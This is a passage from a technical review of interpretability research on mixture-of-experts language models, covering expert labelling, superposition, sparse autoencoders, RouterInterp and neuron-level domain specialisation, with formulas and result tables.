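| Operational (format) | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | LaTeX formatting commands | Closing braces |

The roles only loosely follow the depth of the model, from word parts in early layers through grammar and subject matter to format in the last ones. The example of a semantic expert is in layer 4 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 15, although Herbst and colleagues place such experts mostly in the middle and late layers. The promoted pieces in the first row don't obviously continue chemical names, and Herbst and colleagues warn that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers.

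The bracket closer is their clearest case. Its label scored a perfect 1. The router sends it many kinds of token within formulas, including variables, commands and punctuation, but it nearly always promotes a closing brace or some other continuation of the notation.

They accept that the patent expert comes close to what people mean by a domain expert. It is active in texts from one field and promotes words from that field, so describing it as a narrow operation adds little. But the label doesn't cover the rest of the expert's work, since text from such a small field could fill only part of an average load, as with OLMoE's arXiv expert.

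It is also not the only OLMoE expert whose label concerns law. In layer 7, one expert's label covers judicial reviews and procedural findings, and another's covers case citations. In layer 14, one label covers standards of review and jurisdiction, and another covers court cases. If the labels are right, several experts each handle a part of legal language, even within a single layer.

Some labels are narrower still. An expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE completes role-playing game terms, and might promote "modifier" after "Strength". It mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", at points where a game term is likely to follow. A list of its input tokens would therefore have made it look like an expert for conjunctions and prepositions. Herbst and colleagues describe the entire expert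 as "dedicated to RPG content", but its strongest passages can't establish that, for the same reason as with the patent expert.

The full list of labels is less tidy than the four roles. Many OLMoE labels name a subject, such as surgery, banking or aviation. Others name spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "fl" or a capital E. Some combine things with no evident connection, such as "video game mechanics, music structures, or academic study components" in layer 13, or spiritual, astrological and patent-related contexts in layer 11. In layer 1, about a third of the labels begin with "Mid-word" and describe fragments of names and technical terms in almost the same phrases, so they hardly distinguish one expert from another. The list contains support for each of the rival accounts.

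The instructions to Gemini also made the conclusion more likely. Gemini had to find the common thread in all the examples and give a single hypothesis about the expert's "computational role". A model given such instructions will describe a task if it can, and will look for one description even where two would fit better.

### Trigger words and target words

A label might correctly describe an expert's passages but not the expert's effect on the model's predictions. To test the effect, Herbst and colleagues picked ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. For each expert, Gemini wrote 20 short texts from the label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each text has a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

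They ran the texts through the model and calculated how much each expert in the layer contributed to the target's score. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, multiplies the expert's output by the vector the model uses to score the target word, after adjusting for the final rescaling of the hidden state. When they ranked the experts by contribution, the expert with the matching label came first or among the top eight in most cases. On control texts written for other experts in the same layer, the router didn't pick that expert 80% of the time.

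The tested experts were idle on about 80% of the control texts, but this doesn't by itself show that they are selective. OLMoE activates 8 of 64 experts for each token, so an expert with an average load is idle for 87.5% of tokens. The tested experts were therefore active on the control texts slightly more often than chance would predict.

Ranking in the top eight is also weak evidence, because only the eight active experts contribute anything, so any of them that raises the target's score at all will rank there. First place is more informative, since one of eight equally matched experts would come first 12.5% of the time.

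The router picked the expert consistently on matched texts and about one time in five on control texts. The labels therefore help predict when these experts run on new text, which the test on the top 40 passages could not show. But a text written from a label can only confirm that the expert does what the label describes, and cannot reveal any second function. The experts may have one, since they also ran on about a fifth of the control texts.

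Herbst and colleagues present the result as causal evidence, but direct logit attribution measures only an expert's direct effect on the prediction, not its effect through later layers. An expert in layer 4 has 11 layers after it, so most of its effect may run through them. Chen and colleagues tested language experts more directly by switching them off. The same could be done here by disabling the expert that closes brackets and counting the brackets left unclosed.

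### A score that rises with finer categories

Herbst and colleagues end their argument with an analysis that uses no labels written by a language model. They group OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar output vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. They do this with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. They then compare each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer, using about a million tokens of text.

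Let $P(c)$ be the share of an expert's tokens that fall into cluster $c$, $Q(c)$ the average share over all experts in the layer, and $M(c)$ the midpoint of the two. The specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$S = \frac12 \sum_c P(c) \log_2 \frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac12 \sum_c Q(c) \log_2 \frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The score is 0 if the expert's distribution over clusters matches the layer's average and 1 if the two distributions have no cluster in common. Each expert has two scores, one for the tokens that the router sends to it and one for the tokens that its output promotes.

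For the promoted tokens, scores rise sharply in the late layers, and they are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues read this as strong evidence for narrow tasks. A specialist in a broad field, they argue, should already stand out with 10 broad clusters, whereas a specialist in closing brackets stands out only once brackets have a cluster of their own. The three experts that they study in detail have these scores:

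| Clusters | Bracket closer: received | Bracket closer: promoted | Game terms: received | Game terms: promoted | Asian and African names: received | Asian and African names: promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.054 | 0.146 | 0.122 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.186 | 0.091 |
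| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.102 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

Part of this rise follows from the measure. Suppose a cluster with shares $p$ and $m$ in the expert's distribution and the midpoint splits into smaller clusters with shares $p_j$ and $m_j$. A standard result, the log-sum inequality, says that

$$\sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{m_j} \;\ge\; p \log_2 \frac{p}{m}$$

The same holds for the layer's half of the formula, so splitting clusters can never lower the divergence. The divergence stays the same only if the expert differs from the layer by the same factor in every part of each old cluster. Real experts will hardly ever meet that condition, so nearly any expert that differs from the average will look more specialised as the clusters get finer.

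The only drop in the table, from 0.186 to 0.176, doesn't contradict this. The researchers computed each set of clusters separately, so the 5,000 clusters don't simply subdivide the 1,000. They also subtracted a correction that grows with the number of clusters.

That correction, defined in the paper's appendix, adjusts for chance differences from the average, which even an unspecialised expert would show with few tokens and many clusters. Herbst and colleagues simulate an expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer's average distribution, and subtract its expected score. For an expert with an average share of a million received tokens, that score is only about 0.007 at 5,000 clusters. The simulated expert has no real preferences for finer clusters to reveal, so subtracting its score removes noise but not the effect of splitting.

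The argument also depends on the 10 broad clusters resembling fields. The paper says they capture broad topics such as biology, but its published example at that level is a cluster of word stems that includes "analys", "walked" and "determ". The examples at 50 and 100 clusters are three-digit numbers and fragments in capitals. Economics and computing appear only at 1,000 clusters.

With clusters like these, even a perfect specialist in a broad field could produce the pattern that Herbst and colleagues attribute to narrow tasks. For example, a tenth of the tokens in each of the 10 clusters might be medical, and an expert might promote all the medical tokens, in their usual proportions, and no others. The expert would then draw equally on every cluster, as the layer does, so its score would be 0. Splitting each cluster into medical and other tokens would raise the score to about 0.76, though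 the expert would still cover the whole of medicine.

To interpret the rise, one could compute the same scores for a known field, measuring the words of medical abstracts as a whole against ordinary text. If those scores rose as steeply from 10 clusters to 5,000, a steep rise would not distinguish a field from a task.

Comparing received and promoted tokens at the same number of clusters avoids the problem of splitting. At 5,000 clusters, the bracket closer scores 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for those it promotes, and the game expert shows a similar gap. This supports the claim that an expert can receive an ordinary mixture of tokens and still shift the prediction in a particular direction. The size of the gap is uncertain because the promoted side counts only the highest-scoring tokens, which exaggerates small differences between experts. The expert for Asian and African names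 instead scores higher for received tokens (0.176) than for promoted ones (0.130). It responds to fragments such as "iy" and "uru" inside names and promotes a varied set of other fragments, so the tokens it receives describe it better than those it promotes.

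## Experts as collections of unrelated features, and attempts to describe them in words

Herbst and colleagues' labels describe what an expert does on the tokens where its effects are strongest, about half a per cent of its tokens in OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues tried to explain every case in which a router picks an expert, and concluded that experts typically have many unrelated functions. An expert they chose at random from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and scientific notation, to the last part of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

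Their superposed specialisation hypothesis takes an idea about neurons, superposition, and applies it to whole experts.

### Superposition and interference

Text has far more recognisable properties than a hidden state has numbers. Many researchers assume that a model represents each property, or feature, as a direction, and that a hidden state is a sum of the features present:

$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i + b$$

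Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Hidden states in gpt-oss-20b have 2,880 entries, so at most 2,880 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the model represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and those features are in superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up part of another, which is called interference.

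Suppose a model fits three features into two dimensions by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, it multiplies the hidden state by that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the model recovers each at half its true strength. Superposition therefore causes little error when features rarely occur together. Lasy and colleagues report that Elhage and others (2022) found that small artificial networks tended to keep features at right angles if they often occurred together.

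### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to recover the features from hidden states. Its encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry for each candidate feature, and sets all but the largest few entries to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the hidden state from those few:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

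The vectors $b$ and $c$ are offsets, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. No one specifies the features in advance. After training, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of that feature.

Such autoencoders produced the lists of 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues trained the OLMoE autoencoders, which have 32 features active for each token, and used public ones for gpt-oss-20b, which have 64 or 128 active. The autoencoders rebuild hidden states imperfectly, and in OLMoE they miss 0.7% of the variation between hidden states in layer 3 and 21.8% in layer 15.

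The method suits routers because a router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so it can respond only to directions. But these autoencoders take the hidden state from before the layer's attention, so their features miss whatever context attention adds before the hidden state reaches the router.

A token's active features predict its routing fairly well. Lasy and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each expert to predict from these features whether the router would pick that expert. The average F1 score was 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 in layer 11 of OLMoE. Predictions from the token's identity alone scored 0.30 and 0.56, respectively.

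### Why unrelated features might share an expert

According to the superposed specialisation hypothesis, each expert specialises in "disjoint collections of features", meaning features from micro-domains that are far apart in meaning rather than neighbouring parts of one field.

A router can easily send unrelated features to the same expert. Suppose drug names point in the direction (1, 0, 0) and closing brackets in the direction (0, 1, 0). An expert whose row in the router matrix is (1, 1, 0) gives both a score of 1. Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training should favour such experts. One is load balancing within small batches, which can't explain such experts in OLMoE if its developers balanced load over whole batches. The other is an argument from interference, which depends on several premises.

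The view of experts as collections of unrelated features assumes that each expert handles more features than it has neurons. This is likely but hard to establish. If the features on OLMoE's list were split evenly among its experts, each expert would have 512 features and 1,024 neurons, so it would have enough neurons. But eight experts process every token, so each feature may involve eight experts, which would give each expert 4,096 features to handle with the same 1,024 neurons.

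The argument also depends on the assumption that features interfere only with others in the same expert. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* supports this with a toy model that compresses 20 artificial features and then reconstructs them. Any two features could interfere in a dense version with six dimensions, but features in different experts did not interfere in a version with three experts of two dimensions each. However, that model used only one expert at a time. A layer in gpt-oss-20b adds the outputs of four experts, so features from different experts can still interfere in the sum.

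The toy experts also had less superposition than the dense network, which might suggest that experts are simpler than the hypothesis implies. Lasy and colleagues reply that this result concerns how an expert represents features, while their hypothesis concerns why the router sends tokens to it. For example, an expert could represent ten features without superposition and still receive tokens for ten unrelated reasons.

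The weakest premise is that unrelated micro-domains interfere less because they rarely occur together. Drug names and diseases often appear in the same article, but an expert processes one token at a time, and the token "aspirin" is not the name of a disease. Interference depends on whether both features are active in the same hidden state. This may happen more often for related features, because attention mixes context into the hidden state, but it should be measured. The autoencoders could be used to check whether two features that select the same expert are active on the same token less often than two that select different experts.

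If all these premises hold, unrelated features can share an expert with little disadvantage. Training may still separate them, because other pressures favour doing so. Related micro-domains can share knowledge, so an expert that has learned about diseases may need to learn less about their treatment. The conflicts between subtasks that led Jacobs and colleagues to separate experts in 1991 also seem more likely when the subtasks are unrelated. Xi Wang and colleagues found that texts of the same kind tend to have similar hidden states. This makes it easier for a linear router to send them to the same expert. The toy model can't show which pressure is stronger, because its features are all unrelated and occur independently.

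### How many clusters an expert's features fall into

Lasy and colleagues tested the hypothesis by collecting the 20 features that best predict each expert's selection and asking how similar they are in meaning. To find them, they first measured how close each expert is to being picked for a token:

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

where $s_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router picks the expert if this margin is positive. In the invented four-expert layer, the token $(1, 2)$ gave scores of 1, −1, 2 and 0, with two experts active. Expert 1 has to beat the second-highest score among the others, which is 0, so its margin is 1. Expert 4 has to beat 1, so its margin is −1.

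They then estimated how much the margin would fall if a given feature were absent:

$$c_{if} = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

Here $z_f$ is the feature's activity, $d_f$ is its direction, and the gradient $\nabla m_i$ gives how much the margin changes with a small change in each entry of the hidden state. A feature ranks high for an expert if its average positive contribution is much larger on tokens that go to the expert than on tokens that don't. Each feature can be on only one expert's list, normally that of the expert for which it ranks highest.

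A language model described each feature in words, another model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a standard algorithm sorted these into about 50 clusters. The result for each expert is the number of clusters that contain at least one of its 20 features. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. If features fell into 50 equally large clusters at random, each cluster would be missed with probability $0.98^{20}$, so the expected number would be

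$$50 \times \left(1 - 0.98^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

According to Lasy and colleagues, the domain hypothesis predicts a value of 1. They conclude that experts keep some thematic coherence but cover many separate micro-domains.

A value of 1 is too strict a prediction for a field as broad as medicine. By the paper's definition, a domain consists of several similar micro-domains, and anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures could easily form three clusters. The clusters also depend on how the descriptions are worded, so a feature for punctuation in medical abstracts might be grouped with other punctuation features instead of with medical ones.

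The number of clusters a perfect domain expert should cover also depends on how many experts are active per token. If the 50 clusters were equally common and each token needed only one expert for its subject, 32 experts could divide the clusters at one or two each. But gpt-oss-20b uses four experts for every token, and if all four specialised in the token's field, each expert would have to cover $50 \times 4/32$, or about six clusters. The figure for OLMoE is the same. A fairer prediction for perfect domain experts is therefore between 1 and 6. The measured values are well above that range, so the test still counts against a layer made up only of domain experts, though by a smaller margin than a comparison with 1 suggests.

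The average also fits quite different kinds of expert. An expert with 20 features spread evenly over 14 or 15 clusters would occupy about 11 of them and have no main subject. An expert with eight or nine features in one cluster and the other 11 or 12 scattered at random would also occupy about 11, but it would have a clear speciality and several minor subjects. The number of features in each expert's largest cluster would show which kind is more common.

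The rule that assigns each feature to only one expert may also affect the result. Four experts are active on every token, so many features probably help to select several of them. If a disease feature supports three medical experts, only one can keep it, and the other two must list a different feature instead. If that replacement is less related to the rest of the list, the rule raises the number of clusters. The rule could also lower the number by removing general features, such as those for punctuation, from most experts' lists. The autoencoders have far more features than the lists need, so the effect may be small, but repeating the count without the rule would show how large it is.

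The choice of layers is another limitation. Layer 15 is OLMoE's last layer, where hidden states mainly serve to predict the next word and the autoencoder reconstructs them least accurately. Experts with a clear subject might be more common in the middle layers.

Lasy and colleagues cite another result as evidence that experts respond to several distinct concepts. When they kept only the strongest feature on each token, the classifier for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b had an F1 score of 0.28, compared with 0.79 when it had 128 features. But this result is also consistent with experts that specialise in a single domain, because a medical expert might need hundreds of features to recognise medical text, and all of them could be medical.

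### Experts that write about one theme

A study of what experts contribute to the hidden state gives a less mixed picture. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained autoencoders with about a million features on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so they could divide each feature's activity among the experts exactly. If $w_f$ is the encoder's row for feature $f$, its activity is

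$$z_f = \sum_{i \in T} p_i \, \big(w_f \cdot E_i(x)\big) + c_f$$

and each term of the sum is one expert's contribution. They ignored negative contributions, averaged the experts' shares over a large body of text, and said that an expert dominates a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the total. If all 128 experts contributed equally, each would supply 0.8%.

In each of the three layers, more than half of the features had exactly one dominant expert. The router's weights alone don't explain this concentration. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature on a given token supplied 51% of it on average, whereas the highest-weighted expert had only 23% of the routing weight.

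GPT-5.5 then described up to 2,000 of the features that each expert in layer 30 dominates. For four experts, Zhuo and colleagues measured how many of the descriptions fit a single theme.

| Theme | Share of the expert's features | Share of other experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

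These experts resemble domain experts much more than the superposed specialisation hypothesis would suggest, although their domains are parts of a field. They also show why the interference argument needs a measurement of how often features are active together. Features for Android imports and for database keys in Java are closely related, but they may hardly ever be active on the same token, so they could share an expert with as little interference as unrelated features.

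The four are selected examples, but GPT-5.5 also wrote a label for each of the layer's 128 experts. Most labels name one subject or a group of related ones. Medicine is spread across several experts, with separate labels that include anatomy and physiology, treatment and healthcare advice, genetics and disease, and symptoms and wellness. Roughly 15 labels join themes with no evident connection, such as "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", and "mechanical engineering specifications and botanical morphology". GPT-5.5 could use only nine words per label and had to concentrate on the most frequent terms, so the other labels probably omit smaller themes.

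The proportion of an expert's features that belong to a domain also doesn't measure how much of the expert's work is in that domain, because the sample gives every feature equal weight, however often it is active. If an autoencoder divided Java into thousands of fine features and English prose into a few, an expert could look like a Java specialist even if the expert processed more prose than code. The training data may have contributed to this kind of imbalance, since a quarter of the autoencoders' training text was written-out reasoning and an eighth was instruction-following examples.

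Zhuo and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues could both be right, because they examined different things. The cluster test covers the features that lead the router to pick an expert, while the contribution analysis covers the features that the expert adds to. These can differ, as in the game-terms expert that Herbst and colleagues found in OLMoE, which mostly received common words and promoted a narrow set of others. The two studies also used different models. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is one of 128, so it may well have a narrower role than one of the 32 in the other model. Running both analyses on the same layer would show how much of the disagreement remains.

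Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, suggest another way to test the hypothesis, using a small autoencoder for each expert. They built 128, with 512 features each, for one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Together, the autoencoders accounted for 51.8% of the variation in the experts' outputs. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of experts and autoencoders for every sequence, the figure fell to 38.7%, so each expert's outputs have a recurring structure. Part of this difference arises simply because each expert's outputs span at most 704 of the hidden state's 2,816 dimensions. The features have no descriptions yet, but sorting each expert's 512 features by theme would be a more direct test than sorting 20.

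### From one theme to a list of conditions

Earlier attempts to say what an expert does, such as those for Mixtral, BASE Layers and ST-MoE, mostly looked for one theme per expert and left many experts unexplained. Lasy and colleagues think these attempts failed because they assumed a single concept could describe each expert.

That is one possible reason, but a list of words can also hide a single theme. In the Qwen3 layer, the tokens that weigh most for the expert on algorithms and fitness are "the", "and" and "of". One of its features is active only on the symbol "<=" in a binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list. A word list would include the symbol but not show that it came from a binary search. An uninformative list therefore doesn't show that the expert has many functions.

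Lasy and colleagues developed a method, RouterInterp, that describes an expert by several conditions at once. It first selects 45 features for each expert in the same way as for the cluster test. For each feature, it then collects passages in which the feature is active, including some where the router picks the expert and some where it doesn't. The contrast is useful because, for example, a feature for opening brackets may lead to an expert only when the bracket follows a function name.

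A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads both sets of passages, grouped by feature, and writes one description of when the router picks the expert. Its instructions are to merge groups that show the same pattern and keep the others separate, whereas Herbst and colleagues asked for a single hypothesis. This difference matters because each method makes it easier to find the kind of expert its developers believe exists, although RouterInterp's instructions allow for an expert with only one pattern.

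GPT-5.6 Luna tested each description on 100 new passages. In 15 of them, the router had picked the expert for at least one token, and those tokens were highlighted. In the other 85, the router never picked the expert, and random tokens were highlighted. The model judged whether any highlighted token fitted the description in its context. Two people did the same for 150 passages. They agreed with each other on 81% of them and with the model on 86%, so its judgements seem about as reliable as a person's.

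### How well the descriptions predict routing

The table gives the average F1 scores for three methods. The word list contains the 100 tokens that most often go to an expert, and there is a match if at least one highlighted token is on the list.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

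RouterInterp had the highest score in every layer tested. Lasy and colleagues attribute its better result on OLMoE to simpler routing in the smaller model and to more accurate autoencoders.

They also had a language model write descriptions for gpt-oss-20b from other kinds of evidence, to find out which part of the method helps.

| Evidence for the description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
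| Frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Whole passages in which the expert is active | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Passages grouped by feature (RouterInterp) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

(Each column is an average over experts, so the F1 scores don't follow exactly from the other two columns. The figures for RouterInterp come from the autoencoder with 64 active features.)

Descriptions based on whole passages were too broad, as a phrase like "technical text" would be. They matched four-fifths of the expert's passages, but 70% of their matches were wrong. Lasy and colleagues consider the descriptions based on token pairs too narrow, but the table supports this only weakly, since these descriptions have recall just 5 points below RouterInterp's and precision 8 points below. The labels in the style of Herbst and colleagues are a better example, since 19% of those for OLMoE were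 so specific that they scored exactly zero.

One would expect this pattern if experts have several unrelated jobs. A description of one job misses the others, and a phrase vague enough to cover them all also covers much else. The writer of the whole-passage descriptions had nearly the same instructions as RouterInterp's writer and could also have listed several patterns, so the instructions alone don't explain RouterInterp's advantage. But grouping the passages by feature makes separate patterns easier to notice, and would probably also help with an expert that had one complicated job.

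### Why the same method scored above 0.8 elsewhere

Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, more than twice what their method achieves here. Part of the difference is arithmetic. The F1 score depends on how many of the test passages are positive. In the original test half of them were, so a description vague enough to accept everything would score 0.67. In the test by Lasy and colleagues, only 15% were positive, so the same description would have a precision of 0.15 and a much lower score:

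$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.15 \times 1}{0.15 + 1} \approx 0.26$$

A useful description scores lower in the same way. One that accepts 80% of the positive passages and 20% of the negative ones scores 0.8 in the original test. With 15 positive and 85 negative passages, it accepts 12 positives and 17 negatives. Precision falls to 12/29, or 0.41, and the F1 score to 0.55, although the description is no worse.

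The remaining gap, between 0.55 and the 0.31 that the method scored on OLMoE, probably comes from the choice of passages and the strictness of the judge. The original test used the passages in which the expert had its strongest effects, while the new one used passages from all of the expert's activity. The new judge also rejected matches based only on a shared word or topic. A low score here shows that such a label is a poor guide to when the router picks the expert, though the original labels may still be right about the strongest effects.

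### What a score of 0.49 leaves unexplained

If an expert had RouterInterp's average precision and recall, its description would match nearly 10 of the 15 passages that involve the expert. It would also match about 11 of the 85 that don't, so more than half of its matches would be wrong. The same description would score about 0.72 on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so the low score is partly due to a harder test.

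The test is easier than it looks in another respect. An average expert in gpt-oss-20b processes one token in eight. If each token were routed independently, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would contain no tokens sent to that expert. Passages that never involve the expert are therefore probably unusual, which may make them easier to recognise. Predicting which tokens within an ordinary passage go to the expert would be harder.

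Describing the features in words loses some information. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifier that used all the active features scored 0.73, while RouterInterp's descriptions scored about 0.46. The two tests differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much is lost. Longer descriptions help less and less. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average description but only 0.03 to the score.

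The description of the random expert from layer 12 has specific conditions for injuries and electronic components, but another condition covers code, mathematical expressions, scientific notation, legal citations and medical terminology, including punctuation. That includes most technical writing, so the description is little help in predicting which parts of such text go to this expert.

Lists like this fit the superposed specialisation hypothesis, but the region of hidden states that a router assigns to an expert may still have no meaning in human terms. The router divides hidden states by simple geometric boundaries, and a long list of conditions could approximate a meaningless region without any item being a distinct job. Lasy and colleagues regard RouterInterp's success as evidence that routing follows meaningful features. But the method leaves about a third of an expert's passages unaccounted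 for, so its success supports that view for only part of what an expert does.

They also leave open what the items on a list have in common. The router might group tokens that resemble one another or tokens that need similar processing. If it groups tokens by processing, an expert for "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", one of their examples, might apply the same operation to both, which a description of its inputs would not reveal.

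### A single number for specialisation

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare whole models instead of describing individual experts. It introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses the features the autoencoders extract to measure how strongly a model's experts specialise by meaning. The index did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models became better at predicting text. The researchers suggest that there may be an optimal degree of specialisation.

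The index's uneven trend bears on the claim that mixture-of-experts models work well because their experts specialise. If more specialisation always helped, better models should keep scoring higher on the index. Some specialisation could help, while too much would leave each expert with too little to learn from. An optimum of this kind would fit both the uneven trend and the link between specialisation and prediction that Falke and colleagues found in their eight-language models. The index is less direct evidence on whether experts cover one domain or many micro-domains, because an expert with three narrow, unrelated jobs is also highly selective about meaning.

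## Domain specialisation among neurons inside mixed experts

An expert that handles many kinds of text could still contain separate groups of neurons for medicine, mathematics and code. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that mixture-of-experts models specialise in this way, and that the specialisation doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* had already compared neurons to fine-grained experts. The newer study measures which neurons each domain uses and tests what the model can do without them.

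### The size of a neuron's contribution

On each token, neuron $i$ of an expert has an activation $a_i$. The expert's last matrix has one column $w_i$ for that neuron, and the neuron adds $a_i w_i$ to the expert's output. With $p$ for the router's weight, the neuron's contribution to the hidden state is $p\,a_i w_i$. Zhou's team combines the lengths of these contributions over all tokens $t$ in a domain's text $D$:

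$$I_i(D) = \|w_i\| \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} p(t)^2\, a_i(t)^2}$$

Tokens that the router doesn't send to the expert count as zero. Suppose the column has length 2 and the router sends the expert two tokens. The router weights for these tokens are 0.5 and 0.2, and the neuron's activations are 4 and 5. Multiplying each weight by its activation gives 2 and 1, so the score is 2 × √(2² + 1²), or about 4.5.

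The score doesn't depend on the direction of the output, so a neuron can rank high without helping the model predict the right word. A score in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) also includes the routing weight, but it measures how much a neuron contributes to the predicted word.

For each domain, the researchers rank all the neurons in a layer, regardless of which expert they belong to, and select the top 6.25%. In OLMoE, that is 4,096 of 65,536 neurons. A neuron can be selected for several domains.

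### Overlap within and between domains

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on nine groups of 128 documents each, which they treat as domains. One group is code. The other eight cover four areas, with one group of open-ended text and one of multiple-choice questions for each: everyday conversation and common sense, mathematics, medicine, and Chinese. They selected neurons using half of the documents and repeated the selection with the other half.

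Two random selections would share 6.25% of their neurons. The table gives the actual overlap in per cent, averaged over layers.

| Model | Experts per layer | Same domain, new documents | Different domains | Limit for different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 66.1 | 16.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 66.2 | 19.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 66.4 | 19.3 | 30.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64 | 69.7 | 18.7 | 31.8 |
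| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 57.8 | 15.2 | 48.5 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 74.3 | 23.7 | 39.9 |

Neuron selections for the same domain overlap by 58% to 74%, and those for different domains by 15% to 24%. Some of the overlap within a domain could arise because both halves of its text use the same experts. To control for this, the researchers calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons but those neurons were chosen at random. If an expert with 100 neurons contributed 20 to each selection, the two selections would share 4 of them on average (20 × 20/100). Over a whole layer, this predicts an average overlap of 37.7% in Qwen3 and 17.7% in Qwen1.5, far below the measured 66.1% and 57.8%. The measured overlap was higher than predicted for every domain in every layer.

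The same neurons recur, but they might be the strongest neurons in their experts on any text. The last column of the table gives the overlap two domains would have in that case, with the neurons in each expert keeping the same order of importance for both. For example, if an expert contributed 30 neurons for medicine and 10 for code, all 10 would be among the 30. The measured overlap is below this limit in all six models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that domains use largely different neurons even within the experts they share.

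In Qwen3.5, two domains could share at most 31.2% of their important neurons even if the order inside each expert never changed, because those neurons are mostly in different experts. Sampling variation lowers the overlap further, since two samples of the same domain share only 66% of their neurons. Taking 66% of 31.2% gives 20.6%, close to the measured 19.5%. The same rough calculation for Qwen1.5 gives 28.0%, well above the measured 15.2%. Most of the difference between domains therefore seems to lie between experts in Qwen3.5, whereas in Qwen1.5 much of it seems to lie inside them.

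Only 10% to 24% of neurons, depending on the model, scored at least twice as high for one group of text as for any other. Most of these scored highest for the same group on new documents.

### Removing a domain's neurons

To find out whether the models need these neurons, the researchers removed the top 10% for one domain at a time and tested the model on matching tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3.5. Code has no multiple-choice group.

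| Test | Unchanged | Random 10% removed | Neurons for open-ended text removed | Neurons for multiple choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 98.2 | 93.3 | 0.0 | – |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 97.1 | 96.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 65.4 | 60.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 84.4 | 82.8 | 76.8 | 37.4 |

Removing the code neurons cut programming scores to almost zero in all six models, and removing either set of maths neurons did the same to school maths scores. Removing random neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points. The medical result is less clear, because always answering "yes" would score 55.2% on PubMedQA. Qwen1.5 improved after losing its medical neurons, but only because it had been answering "maybe" to nearly every question and then stopped.

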